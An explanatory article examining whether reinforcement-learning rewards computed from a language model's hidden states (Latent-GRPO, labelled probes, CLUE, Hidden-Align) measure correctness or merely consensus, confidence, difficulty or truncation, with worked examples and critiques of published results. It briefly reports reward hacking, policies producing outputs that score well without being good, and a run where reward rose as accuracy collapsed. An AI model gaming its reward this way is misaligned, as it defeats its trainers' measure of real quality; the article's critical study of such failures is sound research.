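# Rewards from a language model's own hidden states, and whether they measure correctness

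## What is a reward drawn from a model's own hidden states?

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called a reward, and the training algorithm changes the system so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. When a large language model is trained on mathematics, the attempt is a written solution, and the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known one. Some researchers instead derive the reward from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while writing, without checking whether the answer is right. Such a reward can replace the comparison only if it measures correctness, or at least stays close to it as training increases the reward.

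### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) details the standard design, in which the model first replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from earlier tokens, a feedforward block transforms the result, and both add their output to the existing vector. A hidden state is the vector at one token after one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, so a 500-token answer produces 16,000 hidden states, each containing 4,096 numbers.

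After the last layer the model turns the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step in one line:

p(next token) = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

Here h_L is the last layer's hidden state, LN rescales it, and the matrix W_U converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

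Each position in the text can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole text. Researchers therefore often use the hidden state of an answer's last token, called the terminal token, as a summary of the answer. The architecture guarantees this access, but not that the hidden state contains a usable assessment of the answer. At the last layer, the vector's only fixed function is to predict the next token, so experiments are needed to determine whether it also contains such an assessment.

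### Probes, AUROC and calibration

The usual tool for such experiments is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. A researcher collects hidden states from examples with and without the property, fits the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Two simple forms recur. Logistic regression learns a weight vector w and an offset b and outputs a probability,

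p(correct) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes of this form on last-token states from TruthfulQA, a set of questions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The other form needs no fitting. It averages the hidden states of each class, subtracts one average from the other, and scores a new example by the dot product of its hidden state with the difference. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), and found it about as accurate as logistic regression on the larger models they tried.

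A toy case shows how a mass-mean probe and a logistic probe differ. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, with two correct answers at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and two incorrect ones at (1, 1) and (3, 3). The class averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), and their difference is (2, 0), so the mass-mean probe gives the second number no weight. It scores the correct answers 6 and 10 and the incorrect ones 2 and 6, so one correct and one incorrect answer tie. A logistic probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −1 gives both correct answers a probability of 0.73 and both incorrect ones 0.27. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that logistic regression optimises the separation over all the training examples, so it can find a better direction when the averages do not separate the classes well.

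Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines it as the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The toy case has four positive-negative pairs. The mass-mean probe orders three correctly and ties on the fourth, and a tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. The logistic probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

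AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores, while calibration depends on their values. Of 100 answers that a calibrated probe scores at 0.7, about 70 are correct. A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose half the answers in a set are wrong. A probe that gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every incorrect one has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated because its scores are all near 1 when only half the answers are correct. A probe that gives 0.5 to every answer in the set is calibrated, but its scores can't be used to rank the answers.

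A good score on either measure doesn't show what the probe has learned. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that hidden states correlate with labels, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. More importantly for rewards, Bajwa and Poesio warn that performance on data like the training data doesn't show whether a probe has learned the property or features correlated with it.

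### Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer

The reward that hidden states would have to replace is 1 if the final answer matches the ground truth and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI (2025) used rules of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the reference. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. During this training, the R1-Zero model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A probe is a very small learned reward model, and DeepSeek-AI chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking, in which the policy (the model in training) finds outputs that score well without being good.

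The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. Earlier practice required a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops it. For each prompt it samples a group of attempts, known as rollouts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and compares each one's reward R_i with the rest of the group:

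A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + epsilon)

The result, A_i, is the rollout's advantage. Epsilon is a small constant that keeps the division numerically stable (*When Self-Belief Misleads*, 2026). Every token in a rollout has the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, within limits that keep each update small.

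If only the first of four rollouts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Ignoring epsilon, the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that a group with equal scores contributes nothing to training, even if all its rollouts are wrong.

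The formula can turn tiny differences between continuous rewards into large differences in advantage. Rewards of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, as long as epsilon is much smaller than the spread. Distances and probe scores almost never tie exactly, so under GRPO they can change the policy on nearly every prompt, including prompts where all the rollouts are right or all are wrong. These frequent updates, which advocates of such rewards count as a strength, are useful only where the small differences are related to quality.

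### Why replace the checker

A rule that compares two numbers costs almost nothing to run, but grading is more expensive when no rule will work and another model has to judge. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to make fewer false factual claims, and grading those claims required a large model with web search. They estimate that their own reward, which uses probes, costs about a ninetieth as much per rewarded attempt.

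A reward from hidden states also saves training time compared with a model judge, but hardly any compared with a plain rule, where one exists. *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) timed one pass of training for a small model on grade-school word problems. The pass took 768 minutes with GPT-4o as judge (at a simulated two queries a second), 435 with a rule and 431 with a reward from hidden states.

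Some tasks have no reference answer, or only an inadequate one. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) starts from this problem, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) gives the example of changing a large existing codebase, where tests may be missing or unreliable. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that as models match or surpass human experts in a field, people will find it increasingly hard to supply reliable answers. This is probably the best reason to want a substitute for reference answers, but researchers can test a substitute only on tasks where somebody knows the answer, so using it on other tasks relies on extrapolation.

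### Three kinds of signal

*Label-free geometry* computes rewards using only the positions of hidden states, without any labels. Latent-GRPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, takes the hidden state at the final token of each rollout in a group, estimates a centroid (a weighted average position) and gives higher rewards to rollouts whose states are closer to it.

*Probes trained on labels* supply the reward in RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), a method from Prasad and colleagues. When the policy produces a new attempt, no outside judge has to assess its factuality. But the labels used to train the probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web to decide which claims were false. The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* were likewise trained on TruthfulQA's annotations of correct and incorrect answers. A probe thus imitates a checker and takes less effort to run,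 but the checker must first label enough examples to train it, and the probe can inherit the checker's mistakes.

*Confidence read from output probabilities* needs no labels either. One such reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are, on average, from uniform. Another is negative entropy, which favours peaked distributions. If three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39, and if they are equally likely it is 1.10. These rewards are closely related to hidden-state methods because the output probabilities are a fixed function of the last layer's hidden state.

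He et al. place confidence rewards alongside majority voting, which rewards a rollout for giving the group's most common final answer. Voting doesn't use hidden states, but it is the natural comparison for any method that rewards closeness to a group's centre.

### Five things a signal might track

Correctness is agreement with the ground truth. If a model is usually right, its correct answers are also common and often confident, so a signal that tracks how common or confident an answer is can correlate with correctness, sometimes strongly. Even a probe trained on true and false statements may track something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that they therefore cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

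Consensus is agreement among the rollouts, right or wrong. Suppose the answer to a problem is 12 and four rollouts end in 12, 15, 15 and 15:

| Final answer | Checker's reward | Advantage | Majority reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |

The majority reward trains the policy away from its only correct rollout just as strongly as the checker would train it towards that rollout. The terms used in this area can hide the difference between consensus and correctness. For example, Zhang and colleagues call the middle of a group both the "consensus centroid" and the "truth centroid".

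Confidence measures how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate as it writes a single rollout. A model can be confident and wrong, and it can also reach the same answer in four rollouts with low confidence in the wording of each. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on proxies for entropy instead of correctness labels failed to separate correct from incorrect samples.

Question difficulty is a property of the prompt, so a score can track difficulty without distinguishing between answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. A score that gives 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty answers. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC is 0.5. As a GRPO reward, it would provide no learning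 signal, because every answer in a group would get the same reward. *The Confidence Manifold* holds difficulty fixed by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

Surface features include a text's length, wording and format, and how likely its sentences are as language. They can leak into a learned score easily enough that careful builders take precautions. When DeepSeek-AI trained a reward model for helpfulness, it made sure that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the dataset. Bajwa and Poesio trained a deception probe on pairs of conversations whose system prompts described the assistant as honest or deceptive. They did not give the probe the hidden states of those prompts, because it could have learned to recognise the word "deceptive".

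## Does rewarding closeness to a cluster reward the correct answer or the common one?

Latent-GRPO rewards the rollouts whose terminal hidden states lie closest to their group's centroid. It calculates this reward without the ground truth, so the reward favours correct answers only when they form the main cluster. The most detailed published evidence on how often they do comes from a prompt that the model nearly always answers correctly.

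### How Latent-GRPO computes the reward

The policy writes G rollouts for one prompt (eight in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues). From each rollout the algorithm takes h_i, the last layer's hidden state at the terminal token, and divides it by its own length:

u_i = h_i / ‖h_i‖

Every u_i has length 1, so the states now lie on a sphere of radius 1 and differ only in direction. The starting centroid μ is the average of the u_i, rescaled to length 1. The algorithm then measures the straight-line distance from each state to the centroid,

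d_i = ‖u_i − μ‖

and sets σ to the standard deviation of these distances, plus a small constant. Each state gets a weight that falls with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

w_i = exp(−d_i² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−d_j² / 2σ²)

The weighted average of the states, again rescaled to length 1, becomes the new centroid. The algorithm repeats the distances, weights and average up to five times. States far from the current centroid have little influence on the next one, so the centroid moves away from isolated states. The reward is the negative distance to the final centroid, stretched so that the nearest rollout gets 1 and the farthest gets 0:

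R_i = (d_max − d_i) / (d_max − d_min)

Zhang and colleagues call the procedure Iterative Robust Centroid Estimation. They list a temperature of 0.5 in their settings, but it does not appear in their formulas, so anyone reimplementing the method has to guess where to use it.

The final stretching, min-max scaling, has less effect than it seems to, because GRPO's own rescaling of each group's rewards cancels any earlier stretching. But min-max scaling does ensure that the rewards always run from 0 to 1, even when the distances are almost equal, so the epsilon in GRPO's formula can never damp a trivial difference.

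### A worked example in two dimensions

The hidden states in the method's first analysis have 1,024 numbers each. If they had only two, the sphere would be a circle, and a single angle would describe each state. Suppose five rollouts answer one prompt. Three give the same wrong answer and have states at 0, 2 and 4 degrees. The other two are correct and have states at 60 and 62 degrees.

The plain average points to 25.0 degrees. Its distances to the wrong answers are 0.434, 0.400 and 0.365, and its distances to the right ones are 0.601 and 0.634. The standard deviation of all five distances is 0.109. The Gaussian weights are 0.07, 0.23 and 0.70 for the wrong answers and total less than 0.0001 for the two right ones, so the first update moves the centroid to 3.3 degrees. Later updates move it to 5.4 and then 5.0, and it settles at about 5.1.

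| State | Answer | Final distance | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under majority vote | Advantage under a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | wrong | 0.09 | 0.93 | +0.73 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| 2° | wrong | 0.05 | 0.96 | +0.82 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| 4° | wrong | 0.02 | 1.00 | +0.90 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| 60° | right | 0.92 | 0.03 | −1.19 | −1.22 | +1.22 |
| 62° | right | 0.95 | 0.00 | −1.26 | −1.22 | +1.22 |

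The advantages are close to those from a majority vote, and all of them have the wrong sign. The algorithm would have produced the same numbers if the three clustered answers had been right and the other two wrong, and then all the signs would have been correct.

Even when every answer in a group is correct, the rewards still range from 0 to 1. Five correct rollouts at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees receive 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. GRPO then pushes the policy away from the two outer rollouts, which have advantages of −1.07. With a correctness checker, all five would have received the same reward and an advantage of zero.

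### The case that wrong answers scatter

The best argument for the method is that a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues expect correct solutions to converge on one endpoint even if they begin differently, and incorrect ones to scatter because they fail in different ways. If so, the method can reward correct answers even when most answers are wrong.

The toy example shows this if the right answers stay at 60 and 62 degrees but the wrong ones move to 0, 120 and 240. The wrong answers then cancel in the average, so the centroid starts at 61 degrees and ends near 61.5. The right answers get rewards of 0.99 and 1.00, the wrong ones get 0.49, 0.51 and 0, and only the right answers have positive advantages. Two of the five rollouts are right in both versions, so the outcome depends on whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

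Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of scattering in 1,000 rollouts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-4o scored the rollouts. Scores above 0.7 counted as correct and scores below 0.3 as incorrect, which left 53 rollouts in neither group. The 913 correct rollouts were on average 0.249 from the centroid, and the 34 incorrect ones were 1.029 from it, about four times as far. Plots for other Qwen3 models, on science questions and harder mathematics, look similar, but each plot comes from 1,000 rollouts on a single test item.

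These numbers can't separate correctness from consensus, because the correct answer on this item was also by far the most common one. When 91% of the rollouts are correct, the centroid of the whole set will lie near the correct ones almost by construction. The ratio of distances also doesn't measure scatter, since the two averages would have been the same if all 34 incorrect rollouts had sat in one tight clump 1.029 away from the centroid. Incorrect rollouts are also so rare on this item that a group of eight would include one only about a quarter of the time.

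The same paper compares the geometric ranking with an external verifier's ranking in groups of eight, the size used in training. It reports a maximum Spearman correlation of 0.927, from one of three groups selected for display. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The verifier and the geometric score agreed on the best rollout in "up to 85%" of cases according to the main text, and in more than 85% according to the appendix. The paper doesn't compare either figure with the rate for a random pick or for the most common answer. On an item like the plotted one, a random pick is correct 91% of the time.

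Broader evidence comes from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*. They sampled ten rollouts on each of 1,000 mathematics prompts and compared pairs of hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. At the token just before the final answer's box, pairs of correct rollouts were more similar than pairs of incorrect ones or mixed pairs, as we would expect if incorrect rollouts scatter.

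This evidence is still weaker than it looks. A prompt with nine correct rollouts out of ten gives 36 pairs of correct rollouts and no pairs of incorrect ones, while a prompt with one correct rollout gives 36 incorrect pairs and no correct ones. Pooling pairs over prompts therefore largely compares easy questions with hard ones. Wang and colleagues also found that similarity between correct rollouts rose above 0.9 at the answer, which they attribute to the rollouts writing the same answer, but that explanation would apply equally to rollouts writing the same wrong answer.

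At the last token of the response, which Latent-GRPO uses, they saw some clustering, but they describe the distributions as overlapping "with no useful structure" and attribute the remaining similarity to formatting. This conflicts with the plots for Latent-GRPO. Both sets of measurements may be accurate, because the two analyses used different questions, and one compared pairs over many prompts while the other measured distances to a centroid on single items. But a pattern that is obvious on a few selected items and hard to see over 1,000 prompts is a poor basis for a reward that has to work on every prompt.

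### Prompts where most rollouts are wrong

Wrong answers often agree with each other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a 2024 AIME problem whose answer is 104. Their baseline model got it right in 11 of 32 rollouts. Of the 21 wrong rollouts, 8 gave 291, a plausible intermediate value. The right answer was the most common overall, but in groups of eight drawn at random with those frequencies, 291 would outnumber 104 about 28% of the time. In those groups, a reward for closeness to the main cluster would probably favour 291.

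Larger groups reduce this kind of accident. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt and found that the voted answers varied less as the number grew. But no group size helps when the model's most common answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reported that the voted answer was right only 16.56% of the time in its experiments on AIME 2024.

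The same experiments provide the best argument for consensus on hard questions, because 71.71% of the individual rewards were still correct. Suppose three of eight rollouts answer 15, which is wrong, and the other five give five different wrong answers. The vote picks 15, but the other five rollouts correctly get zero, so five of the eight rewards are right. *TR-ICRL* calls this a "lucky reward".

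Under GRPO the luck is less useful, because the three wrong rewards set the direction of training. If a fraction f of the group gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). The three rollouts that answered 15 therefore get +1.29 each, and the other five get −0.77. The advantage of a rewarded rollout grows as agreement falls, from +0.58 when six of eight rollouts agree to +1.73 when only two do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies this amplification and withholds positive rewards unless one answer is clearly dominant. Latent-GRPO lacks this safeguard, because min-max scaling gives some rollout a reward of 1 in every group, however scattered the states are.

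*TRUER* (2026) audited majority-vote rewards and found the same imbalance. In the final stretch of training on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, 82% of reward errors were rewards given to incorrect rollouts. Overall reward accuracy stayed high only because most other incorrect rollouts correctly got zero.

Researchers disagree about how much harm rewarding the common answer instead of the correct one does over a whole training run. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports one run in which the majority-vote reward rose while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. But Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argues that errors on different prompts mostly cancel out.

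All of these results concern votes on final answers, and hidden states could in principle do better. Rollouts in a wrong majority might reach the same final answer by different routes, leaving their terminal states scattered. Testing this would require ranking rollouts by distance to the centroid on prompts where most are wrong, and Zhang and colleagues report no separate result for such prompts. Whether the reward favors the correct answer or the common one matters mainly on these prompts, because when nearly every rollout is right, the policy can learn little from a checker and a consensus reward seldom contradicts it.

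### Accuracy after training

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 2,000 GSM8K problems, on 3,000 competition problems from MATH, and on 4,500 science, logic and mathematics questions from Open-Platypus. They compared Latent-GRPO with two binary rewards, one from a GPT-4o judge and one from a rule that checked answers against the reference. They report no results for the rule on Open-Platypus, because many of its questions lack an answer that a rule can check.

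| Dataset | Reward | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o judge | 53.52% | 64.20% | 72.12% |
| GSM8K | rule | 58.41% | 71.55% | 79.87% |
| GSM8K | Latent-GRPO | 61.25% | 73.88% | 82.34% |
| MATH | GPT-4o judge | 52.94% | 65.77% | 77.44% |
| MATH | rule | 55.63% | 42.14% | 62.63% |
| MATH | Latent-GRPO | 58.47% | 78.51% | 77.53% |
| Open-Platypus | GPT-4o judge | 34.45% | 56.69% | 65.21% |
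| Open-Platypus | Latent-GRPO | 40.56% | 64.82% | 78.06% |

Latent-GRPO has the highest score in every column. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it also beat the judge by 7 to 11 points on all three datasets. The authors attribute this to its continuous rewards, which carry more information than a 0 or a 1, and to the absence of errors from an outside judge.

The comparison with the rule is more important because the rule uses the ground truth. Latent-GRPO beats it by 2.3 to 2.8 points on GSM8K. The table has no error bars, but with one answer to each of 1,000 held-out questions, the standard error of such a difference would be about two points.

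The MATH results look faulty. The 1.7B model trained with the rule scores 42.14%, 13 points below the 0.6B model trained the same way and 24 points below the 1.7B model trained with GPT-4o's judgements. Training with a rule that compares answers with the reference should not do that much worse than training with a language model's judgements. A bug in reading the answers or a collapsed training run would explain the low score better than any property of the reward. Latent-GRPO's score also drops slightly from the 1.7B model to the 4B model, which is odd. Its large margins over the rule on MATH are therefore weak evidence for the geometric reward.

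The table also omits the models' scores before training, so readers can't tell whether any of the three rewards improved the models. As a rough comparison, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the pre-trained models 59.59%, 75.44% and 87.79% on GSM8K, and the two larger models trained with Latent-GRPO score below the corresponding figures. This doesn't prove that training did harm, because Zhang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions and probably prompted them differently.

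A further experiment, with training on a mixture of reasoning data, does report a starting score. It covers five benchmarks: MATH-500, MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (assorted reasoning tasks) and two years of AIME. After training, the average rose from 59.12 to 61.60 at 1.7B and from 78.54 to 81.92 at 4B. At 0.6B it fell from 39.54 to 37.24, with MATH-500 dropping from 77.6 to 67.3. The 0.6B result does not fit the paper's conclusion that Latent-GRPO "consistently maintains or surpasses the performance of base models".

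Both the fall and the rises are unreliable, because the row for the untrained model appears to mix scores from different models. Its mathematics scores match those in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* for the finished Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The BBH scores, and the MMLU scores at the two smaller sizes, match the report's scores for the pre-trained models that came before them. At 4B, the MMLU entry matches the thinking-mode score on MMLU-Redux, a different version of the test.

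The 1.7B model's average rises only because of MMLU and BBH, where it is compared with the weaker pre-trained model. On all three mathematics tests, where it is compared with the finished model, it scores lower after training. The fairer comparison is with models trained on the same data using the GPT-4o judge. Latent-GRPO's average is higher than theirs by 1.24, 0.10 and 1.92 points.

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, give more consistent results. On GSM8K, averaging hidden states over all the tokens instead of using the last one lowers the score by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Averaging over selected tokens, such as mathematical operators and words like "therefore", lowers it by 4.0 to 4.2. Using the plain average of the group as the centroid, without the Gaussian weighting, lowers it by 4.1 to 5.4 points, and all three models then score below the ones trained with the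 rule. The losses from two other ways of finding the group's centre fall in between.

So the whole advantage over the rule depends on the weighting, which in the toy example moved the centroid from 25 degrees to about 5, close to the majority's states at 0, 2 and 4. The ablation is consistent with the weighting finding correct answers more precisely, but it is equally consistent with the reward working better the more strongly it favors the majority, which is usually right on this dataset.

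### The missing comparison with a vote

Training on the majority answer would have separated these explanations. *TTRL* (2025) had already described this method, using a vote over 64 responses and training on 32 of them. Zhang and colleagues discuss majority voting as a way to choose among finished answers. They also state that centroids of hidden states carry richer information than text-based methods, but none of their training runs tests this by using the vote as a reward.

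Since they attribute part of the gain to continuous rewards, a fair control would also need a reward with more than two values. *Two is better than one* (2026) uses such a reward, giving each rollout the share of the group that reached the same answer. Suppose four rollouts answer 15, three answer 12 and one answers 9. An ordinary majority vote gives the 12s and the 9 the same advantage, −1. The vote share gives the 12s −0.26 and the 9 −2.32, so it penalises the second most common answer far less than the rarest one.

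If Latent-GRPO beat this reward under the same conditions, the hidden states would be adding information that the final answers lack, perhaps about whether the same answer was reached by sound or unsound reasoning. If the two scored the same, using the hidden states would just be a more complicated way of counting votes. Hidden states might still be useful for tasks with no short final answer to count, but Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet explored open-ended generation.

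### Rollouts cut off at the length limit

The clusters might also have a cause unrelated to truth or agreement. This is an inference from the published settings, and no experiment has tested it.

Training limits sequences to 8,192 tokens. When a rollout finishes normally, its last hidden state predicts the end of the text. When a rollout hits the limit, it stops mid-sentence, and its last hidden state predicts the next word. The two kinds of state could lie far apart however good the reasoning was. A rollout that is cut off also tends to have no final answer, so a judge will usually mark it wrong. Some wrong rollouts would then be outliers because they are unfinished.

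A rough calculation shows how many rollouts would have to be cut off to explain the GSM8K plot. Assume that distances are measured on the unit sphere, that finished wrong rollouts lie as close to the centroid as correct ones, at 0.249, and that cut-off rollouts lie at right angles to it, at 1.41. To produce the reported mean distance of 1.029, 23 of the 34 incorrect rollouts would have to be cut off. That seems high for grade-school problems, unless the model was writing long chains of reasoning or repeating itself. Cut-offs are much more plausible on competition problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* used an output limit of 32,768 tokens for tests in thinking mode, and 38,912 for AIME.

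Unfinished rollouts could affect training more than they affect the plots. A reward that gives them lower scores trains the policy to finish within the limit, which raises accuracy even if the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A rule-based checker also gives unfinished rollouts no reward, so this could explain why a reward that ignores the ground truth performs about as well as one that uses it, but not why it would perform better. Removing the cut-off rollouts and recalculating the distances would show how much of the separation remains.

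### Pulling together only verified answers

Wang and colleagues also use closeness between hidden states in training, but their method, Hidden-Align, leaves the judgement of correctness to a checker. They train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Among the rollouts that the checker has marked correct, they take the last layer's hidden state at the token just before the answer box and add a small term to the quantity that training minimises:

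L = L_DAPO + 0.001 × (1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of correct rollouts)

The added term trains the model to produce more similar states just before the answer across its correct solutions. It has no effect on incorrect rollouts, and the method skips any group with fewer than two correct rollouts. In the first version of the toy example, it would pull the states at 60 and 62 degrees together and ignore the three at 0, 2 and 4. Latent-GRPO would reward those three. Unlike methods that build clusters from labelled examples beforehand, Hidden-Align needs the checker throughout training.

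On average over eight mathematics benchmarks, it raised the score from 37.37 to 41.20 for the 1.7B Qwen3 model, from 51.97 to 58.16 for the 4B model and from 60.26 to 65.68 for the 14B model, each time compared with DAPO alone. Wang and colleagues then varied the method on the 4B model and averaged over four of the benchmarks:

| Training of the 4B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| DAPO alone | 41.74 |
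| pull correct rollouts together before the answer box | 49.68 |
| pull all rollouts together before the answer box | 42.61 |
| push all rollouts apart before the answer box | 45.25 |
| pull correct rollouts together at the last token | 40.99 |

The variant closest to Latent-GRPO pulls all the rollouts together, whether they are right or wrong. Unlike Latent-GRPO, it acts on the hidden states directly and keeps the checker's reward. It gained 0.87 points over DAPO alone, while pulling together only the rollouts the checker selected gained 7.94. Applying that selective version at the last token, where Latent-GRPO takes its hidden states, removed the gain.

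The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because each score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, and the four benchmarks have only 30 to 45 questions each. The gain also depends heavily on the weight of the added term. Halving the weight reduced the score from 49.68 to 43.76, and multiplying it by five reduced the score to 40.43, below DAPO alone. It is also unclear why pushing all the rollouts apart should work better than pulling them all together if convergence is what helps the model reason.

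## How well do verifiers built from labelled hidden states pick correct answers?

Labels show which hidden states belong to correct answers, whereas a centroid computed without them can lie among wrong answers as easily as among right ones. Once a checker has marked thousands of a model's past answers, researchers can locate the hidden states of the correct and incorrect ones separately and score a new answer by where its hidden state falls. Several groups built such verifiers in 2025 and used them to choose among finished answers without changing the model. The verifiers usually choose better than chance, and often better than far larger reward models, but they don't reliably beat a majority vote.

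### How CLUE measures a reasoning trace

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, built the simplest of these verifiers. It applies to models that write a reasoning trace between an opening and a closing marker before they answer. CLUE takes the hidden states of all L layers at the end of the opening marker and again at the end of the closing marker, then subtracts the first set from the second:

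Δh = h_end − h_start

The result has one row of numbers per layer. Averaging the results over past traces marked correct gives a success centroid, V_succ, and averaging over those marked incorrect gives a failure centroid, V_fail. For a new trace, CLUE measures the straight-line distance from each row to the matching row of a centroid and averages over the layers:

d(Δh, V) = (1/L) Σ_l ‖Δh_l − V_l‖

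The verifier classifies a trace as correct if its Δh, the end state minus the start state, is closer to the success centroid than to the failure centroid. Suppose there is only one layer, each state has two numbers, and the centroids are V_succ = (4, 2) and V_fail = (1, 3). A trace that starts at (1, 1) and ends at (4, 3) has a Δh of (3, 2). This is 1.00 from V_succ and 2.24 from V_fail, so the verifier classifies the trace as correct.

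Liang and colleagues rank several answers to one question only by their distance to the success centroid, so the ranking can contradict the classification. For example, a trace with a Δh of (5, 5) lies 3.16 from the success centroid and 4.47 from the failure centroid, so it is classified as correct. A trace with a Δh of (2.4, 2.6) lies 1.71 from the success centroid and 1.46 from the failure centroid, so it is classified as incorrect, but it ranks higher than the first because it is closer to the success centroid.

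The labels came from a rule that checked final answers. Each model wrote 32 solutions to every AIME problem from 1983 to 2023 and to the harder problems in MATH. Liang and colleagues then drew 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions at random. This balances the classes overall but not within each problem, so the difference between the centroids may partly reflect problem difficulty. Subtracting the starting state removes what the model had computed from the prompt by that point, but a hard question can still affect what the model writes afterwards.

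### Judging single answers

Liang and colleagues first used CLUE to classify individual solutions by two models, Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B, and compared it with GPT-4o as a judge. The AIME tests come from the same competition as much of the labelled data. For WebInstruct, which covers subjects such as physics, law and finance, they computed new centroids from 5,000 of its training questions. GPT-4o supplied the labels and was given the reference answers.

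| Solutions by | Test | CLUE | GPT-4o as judge | Always the more common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 80.9% | 58.6% | 55.0% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 85.2% | 59.2% | 65.0% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 81.1% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | WebInstruct | 60.4% | 54.0% | 68.4% |
| Polaris-4B | WebInstruct | 59.2% | 48.1% | 56.1% |

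The last column is calculated from the proportions of correct and incorrect solutions reported in the paper, and does not itself appear there. For AIME, the GPT-4o column gives the result from the better of two settings, the one where the judge saw only the text after the reasoning.

CLUE is more accurate than the judge in every row. On Nemotron's AIME solutions, it also beats giving every solution the same verdict by more than 20 points, although a verifier that could only tell which problems Nemotron can solve would do well here too. Polaris solves most of the problems, and CLUE's margin over a constant verdict there is about two points. CLUE correctly labels 89.5% of Polaris's correct AIME 2024 solutions but only 51.3% of the incorrect ones. The figures for GPT-4o are 84.3% and 63.1%, which is better if both kinds of error matter equally.

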